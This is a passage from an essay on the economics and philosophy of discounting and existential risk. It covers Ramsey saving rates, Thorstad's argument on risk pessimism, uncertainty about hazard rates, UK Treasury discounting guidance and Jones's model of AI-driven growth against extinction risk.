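The Ramsey formula shows how large the sacrifice might be. Suppose capital earns a constant return *r*, however much of it people accumulate, and all income comes from capital. People should save more whenever the return is above their discount rate and less whenever it is below, so on the best path the two are equal. With no pure time preference, *r* = *ηg*, and consumption should grow at *g* = *r*/*η*. For consumption to keep growing at that rate, capital must grow at *g* too. Each pound of capital earns *r* a year, of which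 people must reinvest *g*, so the share of income they save is

*g*/*r* = 1/*η*.

At a 5% return with *η* at 2, consumption should grow by 2.5% a year, and people should save half their income. With *η* at 1.25, they should save 80%. At 1 the formula gives 100%, which would leave nothing to live on. In that case there is no best plan, because a society that saves less than everything can always do better in the long run by saving a little more.

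A small amount of pure time preference barely reduces the share of income saved, which becomes (1 − *δ*/*r*)/*η*. Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, used this kind of calculation to criticise Stern, whose 2006 review of climate economics for the British government set *δ* at 0.1% and *η* at 1. At a 4% return, those values imply saving 97.5% of income. With *η* at 1.25, reducing saving to a quarter of income would take a *δ* of 2.75%, which gives an effective horizon of 36 years. If avoiding excessive saving is a good reason for pure time preference, it seems to justify a much higher rate than most defenders of pure time preference want.

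This result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant return. In standard growth models, returns fall as capital accumulates, and technology improves regardless of how much people save. If the population is constant and *η* is 1, a fully patient society in such a model ends up saving a share of income equal to capital's share, which is typically about a third. That rate is high for many countries, but it would not leave people destitute.

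Parfit replied more generally that if there is a limit to the sacrifices morality can require of one generation, we should say so directly, and not pretend that later people's welfare matters less. Unlike such a limit, a discount rate would also excuse us from small sacrifices that guard against terrible harms in the distant future. This seems right to me, and it fits the choice about ruin fairly well. Turning down the policy means going without one extra year's worth of welfare once, whereas the saving rule could require half of everyone's income every year. But a society that had to refuse many such gains might still reach the limit.

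### Comparing futures that never end

Zero pure time preference can also make *V* infinite, if the future might last forever and nothing else reduces the weight on later years. The basic rule then can't be used to choose between refusing the policy and adopting it. Since 99.9999% of an infinite amount is still infinite, both options have infinite expected value.

Even if we rank whole futures without totalling their welfare, we can't always ignore the order of the years. Suppose every even-numbered year is good in one future, only years divisible by four are good in another, and all other years are equally bad. The first future is clearly better, since it is sometimes better and never worse. But both contain infinitely many good years and infinitely many bad ones, so rearranging the years of one can produce the other. If the order of years never mattered, the two futures would have to be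 equally good.

Economists therefore tried a weaker form of impartiality, which requires only that swapping two generations' welfare makes no difference. In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that no complete ranking of endless futures can satisfy even this requirement along with two other plausible conditions. One is that a future gets better if some generation gains and none loses. The other is continuity, which means roughly that tiny changes in every generation's welfare cannot reverse a clear ranking.

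Tjalling Koopmans had reached a related result in 1960. He considered rankings that are continuous, respond to changes in the first period, and keep two futures with the same first period in the same order when that period is removed and everything after it moves one period earlier. He proved that any ranking that meets these and a few further conditions must show some impatience. The theorem shows only that impartiality is incompatible with this set of conditions, though it is sometimes taken as a justification for discounting. Someone who is confident that all generations count equally can reject one of the conditions instead.

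The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, gives up completeness. One future is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. If the government refuses the policy with a one-in-a-million risk, the expected total after *T* years is *T*. If it adopts the policy, the expected total is 1 + 0.999999*T*. Refusing moves ahead after a million years and stays ahead, so it is the better choice. With no other danger and no discounting, the same happens for any finite gain and any risk above zero, so the break-even risk is zero.

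In some cases the criterion gives no answer. For example, one future might be worth 2 every year and another 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. The lead in total welfare then changes every year, so neither future stays ahead for good.

If the future is physically finite, these problems mostly disappear. Welfare over a finite number of years has a finite total, which does not depend on the order of the years and rises whenever one generation gains. The end of star formation and the limits on how far settlers can travel suggest that the future may be finite in practice. But a decision-maker would have to be certain of this, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of an endless future with steady welfare makes the expected total infinite. The expected total can also be infinite when every possible future is finite, if very long ones are likely enough. For example, if the chance of lasting more than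 *T* years falls only in proportion to 1/*T*, the expected length is infinite. If welfare is steady and the hazard rate never drops below some positive level, the expected total is finite without any pure time preference.

### What governments do

Stern agreed with Ramsey about pure time preference. The 0.1% in his review accounted only for the chance that humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. Beard and Kaczmarek note that a risk of this size would make people more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The risk is still lower than Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century, which is about 0.18% a year.

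Such a rate should include only the background risk. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that if a policy itself adds to the risk, the government should count the full value of what might be lost, as the basic rule does with *p*.

In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Discounting* guidance still included a catastrophic-risk allowance of 1% a year, ten times Stern's figure. The table shows what each allowance would imply if it consisted entirely of extinction risk.

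| Allowance | Yearly rate | Chance of surviving a century | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| UK catastrophic-risk term | 1% | 37% | one in 22,000 |

According to Freeman and Groom, the Treasury's 1% combined existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in proportions that nobody had specified. They recommend keeping the 1% but redefining it as a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to be greatest when society is already doing well. It would then give no information about humanity's chance of survival. They propose −0.5% for projects such as pandemic preparedness, whose benefits are greatest when things go badly, and this figure cannot be a probability of extinction because it is negative.

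Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5% from the discount rate to allow for rare economic disasters, because an extra pound is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poorer. The risk of extinction raises the rate instead, because nobody would be left to benefit.

On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury changed the approach to discounting in *The Green Book*, its manual for appraising public spending, and cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

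The February guidance had also required a second calculation, without pure time preference, for projects lasting more than 50 years. It cited Stern's view that pure time preference is indefensible when a decision irreversibly transfers a lot of wealth from the future to the present. Leaving it out raised the present value of a pound of benefit in a century only modestly, from about 5 pence at the standard rates to about 8 pence, because the other parts of the discount rate remained.

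Freeman and Groom recommend dropping this test and showing the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. Beyond 125 years, they recommend estimating the effects on welfare directly instead of using a standard rate, because small errors in the rate compound into huge differences.

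## What if ruin is likely sooner or later anyway?

Under the basic rule, the expected loss from an added risk of ruin is *p* × *V*, and *V* is small if humanity will probably die out before long whatever it does. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that believing the danger is high therefore tends to weaken, rather than strengthen, the case for reducing it.

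People often believe both that the risk of ruin this century is very high and that the best ways of lowering it are astronomically valuable. Thorstad's argument concerns this pair of beliefs. It uses a risk of 20%, which is close to Ord's one in six and to the median guess at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. Thorstad accepts expected value as the standard and counts future lives in full, so the argument should have force even for people who hold both beliefs.

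### The value of surviving one more century

The simplest version, which Thorstad takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, counts time in centuries. Every century that humanity survives is worth *v*, the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and nothing of value comes after extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the future is worth

*V* = *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)^2 + (1 − *r*)^3 + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

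At a risk of 20% a century, that is four centuries of present-day welfare. At 0.1% it is 999.

Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival brings this century's *v* and then the same prospects as before, which together are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

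*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of a proportional cut in this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of welfare, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is high, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity then has less of a future to save. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century. Cutting it by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, which for eight billion people comes to less than one year of one person's life. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

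Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% may be much harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so perhaps we should compare cuts of the same absolute size. On that comparison, high risk weakens the case for safety even more. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is five years of welfare if the risk is 20% a century and 50 years if it is 2%.

The same arithmetic applies to a policy that adds to the risk. If the risk of ruin is 20% a century, surviving this century is worth 500 years of welfare, so a policy that gains one year of welfare breaks even if it adds a 0.2% risk of ruin. The policy with a one-in-a-million risk has an expected loss of about four hours of welfare, so the government should adopt it.

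A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, less than half the Treasury's rate of pure time preference. In a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad suggests that people who want to give the far future little weight could rely on this risk instead of pure time preference.

### Growth and lasting protection

The result depends partly on the assumption that every century is worth the same. If the *N*th century from now is worth *N* times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. If it is worth *N*^2 times as much, the cut is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*^2. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of a one-tenth cut, measured in centuries of present-day welfare.

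| Growth in value | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes safety more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is smallest for people who think the risk is high. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% a century should value the cut in risk about 11,000 times as highly as someone who puts the risk at 20%.

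Cubic growth, which would come from settling space in all directions, would make the cut in risk worth more, at 60 centuries, but only if the growth began at once. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting 20 centuries, so if the expansion began only then, it would add less than one century to the cut's value. Thorstad also points out that demographers expect the world's population to shrink, and that even a spacefaring society might not want to expand in every direction for thousands of years.

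Protection that lasts longer than a century helps less than one might expect. Removing all risk for the next *N* centuries is worth *N* centuries. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. If the risk starts at 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century. Permanently cutting it by nine tenths is worth only 45 centuries, because the remaining 2% risk per century still brings extinction fairly soon.

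### A time of perils

Many people who think the risk is high now also think it will fall, a view called the time of perils hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a stage at which civilizations discover how to destroy themselves and either learn to control that power or perish.

Suppose the risk is *r* a century for *N* centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level *s*. The safe era is worth *S* = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s* to a society that reaches it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

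*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *S*.

The part before the plus sign is the extra welfare expected during the perils, which is always less than *fv*. The rest is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, times the value of the safe era.

If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and one in a million per century after that, *S* is about a million centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it, and humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next. The cut is therefore worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000,000, or about 16,000 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century.

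The result is sensitive to how long the perils last and how safe the period after them is. The next table keeps the risk during the perils at 20% and gives the value, in centuries, of the same cut. The entries for later risks of 1% and 0.01% are Thorstad's, and the bottom row uses the same formula.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
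| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |
| one in a million | 16,000 | 2,700 | 290 | 0.5 |

*High risk, low reward* compares this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life will probably follow, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If the danger lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

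If the time of perils is short, the intuition that greater danger makes safety more urgent is also partly right. If the perils end with this century, the main term is *fr* × *S*, so doubling the present risk doubles the value of cutting it by a given fraction. If they last two centuries, the value of that cut rises with the risk until the risk reaches 50% a century, then falls.

A more dangerous background still lowers the stakes of an added risk of fixed size, but the stakes remain enormous. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million, surviving this century is worth about 80 million years of welfare. The policy with a one-in-a-million risk has an expected loss of 80 years instead of four hours, so the government should refuse it.

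### Shorter periods and shorter-lived measures

Dividing time into centuries is too coarse for many real decisions. For example, a law that reduces some danger might last only until the next government repeals it. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán divides time into years and allows any sequence of risks and values.

In one example, the risk of ruin is 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for the next five years adds about 0.56 percentage points to the chance of surviving them. Over a 10,000-year horizon, the future is worth roughly 5,100 years of present-day welfare, so the measure that halves the risk is worth 28.6 of those years.

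A more realistic measure might cut the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The table converts Muñoz Morán's results for such a measure into units of present-day welfare.

| Growth in value | Constant risk | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Linear | 1 day | 11 months |
| Quadratic | 9 days | 182 years |
| Cubic | 4 months | 54,600 years |

Adding a second dangerous period, some centuries after the first, lowers the time-of-perils values by a little under a fifth, so the hypothesis does not have to be exactly right about there being only one. How low the risk falls between and after these periods matters more. Even at a risk of 0.01% a year, humanity has only about one chance in 10^43 of lasting another million years.

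The value of a measure also depends on how long its effect lasts. With constant risk and no growth, extending a cut in risk from one year to 50 makes it about 47 times as valuable, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half. Muñoz Morán doubts that many measures will make a difference for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change, and because someone else might eventually have done the same thing.

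### Reasons to expect the danger to pass, or not

People who think the risk is high now usually point to how destructive technology has become. Future technology will probably be much more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall from 20% per century to one in a million needs to explain a 200,000-fold drop. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers several explanations and finds none convincing.

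Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about why this should happen or how it would make people so much safer. Greater unity might help, because national governments care mainly about their own citizens, while a world government would care about everyone. But India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would care about less than seven times as many people as either of their governments does now. Even if unity cut the risk twentyfold after a two-century time of perils, to 1% a century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only 1.6 centuries. Governments could also become more patient, for example by appointing commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

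People may also buy more safety as they get richer. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that it works for dangers from technology itself, since safety research can create new dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 for the coming century, a tiny part of his total of one in six. An engineered disease that could kill everyone on Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer from each other's disasters, but Thorstad thinks it will be many millennia before they exist, too late to make the time of perils short.

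Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the time of perils because, he says, it would take too long to discuss in one paper. Several of the replies rely on this possibility. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a transition risk if it is possible at all, because humanity would have to survive its arrival only once. A benign superintelligence in overall control might then also protect people from the other dangers. This argument holds only if surviving that arrival ends the danger from AI. If every later system could also go wrong, AI would be a state risk, meaning a danger that humanity has to survive again every century.

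In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell describes two ways the risk might become very low within several centuries. People might spread so widely among the stars that no disaster could reach them all, or safe AI might improve defences much more than it improves weapons. Chappell calls both speculative and doesn't claim that either is likely. But he argues that Thorstad would have to be extremely confident that neither will happen, and he thinks nobody can be that confident about technology several centuries from now.

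Thorstad has answered that strong, implausible claims need substantial evidence before they deserve even a small probability. This seems fair, but it also applies to the claim that risk will stay at 20% for thousands of centuries, which is a strong claim about the distant future. The disagreement is then about how much credence to give each possibility, and averaging over them heavily favours the safer ones.

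### When nobody knows the hazard rate

With a known, constant hazard rate, the survival probability falls exponentially. If the rate is unknown, we need to work out the survival probability under each possible rate and then average those probabilities. Averaging the rates first gives a very different answer.

Suppose we have 90% credence that the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and 10% credence that it is one in a billion. The average rate is about 0.09% a year, and a civilization that faced exactly this rate would last about 1,100 years on average. But the two possible rates correspond to expected durations of 1,000 years and a billion years. The true expectation is

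0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 100 million years.

Nearly all of this comes from the less likely rate. The table shows how the average survival probability changes over time. For each time, it also shows how much credence someone should give the lower rate if humanity has survived that long, and the hazard rate that this credence implies.

| Years from now | Survival probability | Credence in the lower rate, given survival | Hazard rate |
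|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 23% | 0.077% |
| 5,000 | 10.6% | 94% | 0.006% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 99.96% | one in 2.4 million |

The longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the true hazard rate is the lower one. If the rate is 0.1%, humanity will almost certainly have died out within 10,000 years, so anyone still alive then can be nearly sure that the lower rate is correct. The effective hazard rate therefore falls over time, even though the true rate never changes. A planner who applied today's average of 0.09% forever would ignore this decline.

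For the policy with a one-in-a-million risk, the expected loss is about 100 years, so the government should refuse. It should still refuse if its credence in the lower rate were 1%. The expected loss equals the policy's benefit when that credence is about 0.1%.

In practice, people are unlikely to divide their credence between just two rates. Mathematicians often use a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers. It has a shape parameter *a* and a second parameter *β*, and its average is *a*/*β*. Averaging *e*^(−*ht*) over a gamma distribution for the hazard rate *h* gives a survival probability of

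(1 + *t*/*β*)^(−*a*),

which eventually falls as a power of time instead of exponentially. The effective hazard rate is *a*/(*β* + *t*), which starts at the average and falls towards zero.

If *a* is 1, the gamma distribution becomes an exponential one, in which lower rates are always more likely than higher ones. The survival probability is then 1/(1 + *t*/*β*). *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) describes how Sozou used this case in 1998 to explain why people and animals discount steeply at first and then more and more gently, which is called hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts this way may simply be uncertain about the danger. A similar curve results if we think every level of risk per century from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 1/(*n* + 1).

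The next table compares gamma distributions that all have an average hazard rate of 0.1% a year. It gives the value of a steady future in years of present-day welfare, counted up to a horizon of a billion years.

| Belief about the hazard rate | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| *a* = 2 | 3% | 2,000 |
| *a* = 1 | 9% | 13,800 |
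| *a* = ½ | 22% | 1.4 million |

When *a* is 1 or less, the expected duration over an endless horizon is infinite. But when *a* is 1, the expected duration grows so slowly that it is less than 14,000 years over a billion-year horizon, so the government could adopt the policy with a one-in-a-million risk. When *a* is ½, the expected loss is 1.4 years and the government should refuse.

So uncertainty about the hazard rate does not by itself make the future enormously valuable. The distribution with *a* at 1 puts only about a one-in-a-million probability on rates below one in a billion a year, compared with 10% in the two-rate example. The expected value of the future therefore depends heavily on how much probability we give the lowest rates, and we have the least evidence about those.

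### The same argument about interest rates

Economists had already worked out this kind of averaging for interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, began from a common unease about discounting at a constant rate, which implies that a disaster four centuries from now should matter much less than the same disaster in three centuries. Almost nobody feels that way.

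Weitzman's explanation was that nobody knows what the return on capital will be in the distant future, since it depends on technology, the environment and much else. Suppose it will be either 1% or 5% forever, with equal probability. A pound received in a century is worth 37 pence today at 1% and less than a penny at 5%, so its average value is 19 pence. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only 5 pence. The 5% case contributes almost nothing to the 19 pence, so after a century the effective rate is only about 1.1% a year, and it keeps falling towards 1%.

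More generally, the effective rate at any date is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor (the present value of a pound received at that date). Discount factors shrink faster at higher rates, so the average eventually approaches the lowest possible rate.

The result also led to a puzzle, which Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004. If planners convert today's costs into their future value, instead of converting future benefits into their present value, the effective rate seems to rise towards the highest possible rate. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) showed that the two methods agree once people plan their consumption optimally and planners adjust the probabilities for risk. The long-run rate then declines towards its lowest possible value. The puzzle does not affect the hazard rate in the same way, because the overall chance of surviving is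 by definition the average of the chances under each possible rate.

Farmer and Geanakoplos, in *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, considered a discount rate that changes unpredictably from year to year. If the rate is equally likely to rise or fall by a given proportion each year, the value of a distant pound eventually falls in proportion to one over the square root of time. A gamma distribution with *a* at ½ gives the same long-run pattern, which puts much more weight on the far future than any constant rate above zero does.

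Weitzman's argument works only if the low rate persists. He acknowledged that if rates tend to return very slowly to a long-run average, the result can hold for distant centuries but fail for more distant millennia. The argument for safety has the same limit. In the two-rate example, suppose the safe condition has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of breaking down, after which the hazard rate is permanently 0.1% a year. A safe civilization would then last about 11,000 years on average, and the overall expected survival time would drop from 100 million years to 2,000.

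### How much credence is enough?

The researcher Carl Shulman used Weitzman's result to argue against an online essay that said catastrophes will always keep the discount rate above zero. According to the essay, old dangers remain, new technologies create more, and dangerous tools keep getting cheaper. The essay put the long-run risk at one in 10,000 a year and calculated that humanity could expect to last another 8,200 years.

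Shulman thought humanity, if it survives, had a better than even chance of becoming very safe within a few centuries. Wealth and technology could protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilization could stop engineered diseases, and AI systems could enforce treaties for billions of years. When asked about the remaining risk, Shulman suggested around one in a million per century. An even chance of a future that safe adds about 50 million years to humanity's expected survival. Even a one in 12,000 chance would double the essay's estimate.

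We can run a similar test with Thorstad's own numbers. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries, then either drops to a very low level or stays at 20% forever. The table shows the credence in lasting safety above which a government should refuse a policy that offers a one-year gain.

| Expected length of the safe era | Policy adds a one-in-a-million risk | Policy adds a one-in-10,000 risk |
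|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | adopt even if certain of safety | one in 84 |
| 100 million years | one in 80 | one in 8,400 |
| 10 billion years | one in 8,000 | one in 840,000 |

If the perils last ten centuries instead of two, and the safe era would last 100 million years, the government must be about six times as confident that safety will follow to justify refusing the one-in-a-million policy. If the perils last fifty centuries, it should adopt the policy even if it is certain that safety will follow, because humanity has almost no chance of surviving until then.

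With a moderately long safe era, the required credence is therefore high enough for reasonable people to disagree about. But it becomes so low for extremely long eras that thinking the time of perils is unlikely isn't enough to justify taking the risk. Thorstad would then need to show that lasting safety is extraordinarily unlikely, which is much harder than finding gaps in the arguments for it.

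### Does fear of ruin make people less patient?

Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

In their model, humanity faces a risk *M* of extinction in each period, and each person faces a separate risk *m* of dying. Someone who cares only about their own consumption multiplies its value by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) for each period of delay. A family that stays the same size multiplies the value of its consumption by 1 − *M*, because its children replace the members who die.

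A change in *M* therefore has a proportionally larger effect on people who care about their descendants. If *m* is 1% a year and *M* rises from 0.2% to 1%, the selfish person's effective horizon falls from about 83 years to 50, while the family's falls from 500 years to 100. These horizons depend on the risk people believe they face, and they can't check that belief against past cases because humanity can go extinct only once.

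Growiec and Prettner warn of a possible feedback loop in which greater danger makes people more impatient, impatient people spend less on prevention, and the danger grows. They derive the effect of danger on impatience mathematically, but argue only in words that impatience reduces spending on prevention. That second conclusion depends on what kind of prevention people can buy.

In Thorstad's simplest model, if the risk of ruin is the only reason to discount the future, a given proportional cut in the present risk is worth the same at any level of danger. If people also have some pure time preference *δ*, the cut is worth more when the hazard is higher. Cutting one year's hazard *h* by a fraction *f* is then worth about *fv* × *h*/(*δ* + *h*), where *v* is now a year's welfare. At the Treasury's *δ* of 0.5%, a 10% cut is worth less than a day of welfare if the hazard is 0.01% a year, and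 about ten days if it is 0.2%.

The paradox does hold when risk is cut by a fixed absolute amount, but only fairly mildly. With the same time preference, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is worth about 17 hours at the lower hazard and 12.5 hours at the higher one. The paradox is stronger for measures that take decades to work, since humanity might not survive long enough to benefit from them.

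Growiec and Prettner also describe the opposite danger. Governments mostly behave as though extinction risk were close to zero, and people who believe that have no reason to pay for prevention. The two economists see one way for people to acknowledge the risk without becoming less patient, which is to believe that a particular measure will lower it. People could then approve the measure and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time.

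## What if the gain lasts as long as the loss?

A longer future makes the possible loss larger but does not change a temporary gain, such as the one extra year of welfare in the earlier example. Other benefits, such as eradicating a disease, might last as long as humanity does.

Suppose a policy raises welfare by a fraction *q* in every future year and adds a probability *p* of ruin. Adopting it changes the expected value from *V* to (1 − *p*)(1 + *q*)*V*. *V* cancels, and adopting is better when

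*p* < *q*/(1 + *q*).

For a permanent 1% improvement, the break-even ruin risk is 0.99%, whether the government counts a century or a trillion years. Discounting and background danger don't change this figure either, because they shrink the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

Without discounting, a 1% improvement that lasts a century adds up to one year of present-day welfare, the same as the one-year gain. If it lasts a billion years, it adds up to 10 million such years and justifies about 10 million times as much risk as the one-year gain.

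Few improvements are permanent. If the effect fades at a rate *d* a year, the improvement is worth *qv*/(*k* + *d*) in a steady future, while the whole future is worth *v*/*k*, so the break-even risk is roughly *q* × *k*/(*k* + *d*). The table applies this to a 1% improvement.

| Average life of the improvement | *k* = 0.1% a year | *k* = one in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.09% | one in a million |
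| 10,000 years | 0.9% | one in 10,000 |
| Permanent | 0.99% | 0.99% |

An improvement that lasts 10,000 years is as good as permanent if the effective horizon is 1,000 years, but temporary if the horizon is a million years. In the second case, a longer horizon again counts in favour of avoiding ruin.

### The area between two futures

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives a general way to compare lasting changes. Ord draws a curve showing how much value humanity produces each year. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, which equals the average yearly value *v̄* times the duration *T*. An action replaces this curve with another, and the action's value is the area between the two. Ord uses no pure time preference.

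The table gives the value of several idealised changes. In a speed-up, humanity passes through every later stage of its history faster, and *f* is the fraction of time it saves.

| Change | Effect | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rise | Adds *b* to every year | *bT* |
| Enhancement | Raises every year by a fraction *q* | *q* × *v̄T* |
| Speed-up, same end date | Humanity gets further before the end | *f* × (final yearly value − *v̄*) × *T* |
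| Speed-up, earlier end date | Humanity also reaches its end sooner | −*f* × *v̄T* |
| Less near-term risk of ruin | Raises the chance of survival by a fraction *s* | *s* × *v̄T* |

The duration appears in every row, so it cancels when we compare any two. (It does not appear in the value of bringing all progress forward by a fixed number of years.) Reducing near-term risk has the same form as an enhancement. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is a relative increase of 1.25%, so it is worth as much as making every future year 1.25% better.

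A fixed yearly gain can be worth far less than avoiding ruin, even if it lasts as long as the loss would. If humanity settles the galaxy and the average year becomes a million times as valuable as a year today, a gain equal to 1% of present-day welfare every year adds only one hundred-millionth to the total.

Ord also points out that many apparently permanent improvements would have happened later anyway. If one scientist makes a discovery, another would usually have made it some years afterwards, so the first scientist contributes only the benefit during those years. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, which suggests that its inventors only made it happen sooner. Ruin is much more likely to make a permanent difference, because nobody can reverse it.

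### Faster growth against a risk of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In its simpler model, society chooses how many years, *y*, to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries an extinction risk *h*. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, everyone consumes the higher amount forever, with no further growth.

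Let *u*(*c*) be the welfare that a person gets in a year from consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. For *N* people and a combined discount rate *k*, the expected value is

*e*^(−*hy*) × *N* × *u*(*c*)/*k*, where *c* = *c*₀*e*^(*gy*)

and *c*₀ is consumption today. One more year of AI puts the whole future at risk, at an expected cost of *h* × *Nu*(*c*)/*k*. It also raises consumption by *gc*. If *u*′(*c*) is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption, the benefit is *g* × *Ncu*′(*c*)/*k*. Society should continue as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, and stop when they are equal. The factor *N*/*k* appears in both, so the size of the population and the discount rate drop out. What remains is

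*u*(*c*) / [*cu*′(*c*)] = *g*/*h*.

Jones writes this as *v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *δ* is the yearly extinction risk instead of pure time preference. The left side is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v*(*c*) is about 6 today. The right side is the growth society gets for each unit of risk.

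As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and eventually further growth is not worth the risk. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, *η*. The table shows the best choice if the AI brings 10% growth at a yearly risk of 1%.

| Curvature | Years of use | Consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
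| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% annual risk. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises by 1 each time the logarithm of consumption rises by 1. Going from 6 to 10 therefore requires consumption to grow by a factor of *e*^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk is 67%.

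If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio *g*/*h* is 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so society should stop at once at all three levels of curvature. The threshold for stopping at once is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones says the 1% and 2% figures are made up for illustration, and the drop from 40 years of use to none shows that the exact answers deserve little weight.

Under logarithmic utility, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a gamble that raises expected welfare by only 12%. Welfare per person rises from 6 units to 10 if society survives, and multiplying 10 by the two-in-three chance of survival gives an expected 6.7.

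### Why a ceiling on welfare matters

When *η* is above 1, yearly welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. With *η* at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, Jones's figures give

*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*.

Welfare is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better, so it could not justify a risk of extinction above one in seven. With *η* at 3, the limit is one in thirteen. With logarithmic utility, welfare has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of *η* above 1.

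Curvature also makes people's views depend on their income. With *η* at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. For that person, AI that brings 10% growth would be worth using at any yearly risk below 4%.

In this model the whole gain is permanent, because the economy does not grow at all without AI. Jones's second model drops that assumption. Consumption grows at a rate *g*₀ even without AI, and society faces a one-off choice about adopting it. If AI would make consumption infinite at once, the highest acceptable risk is

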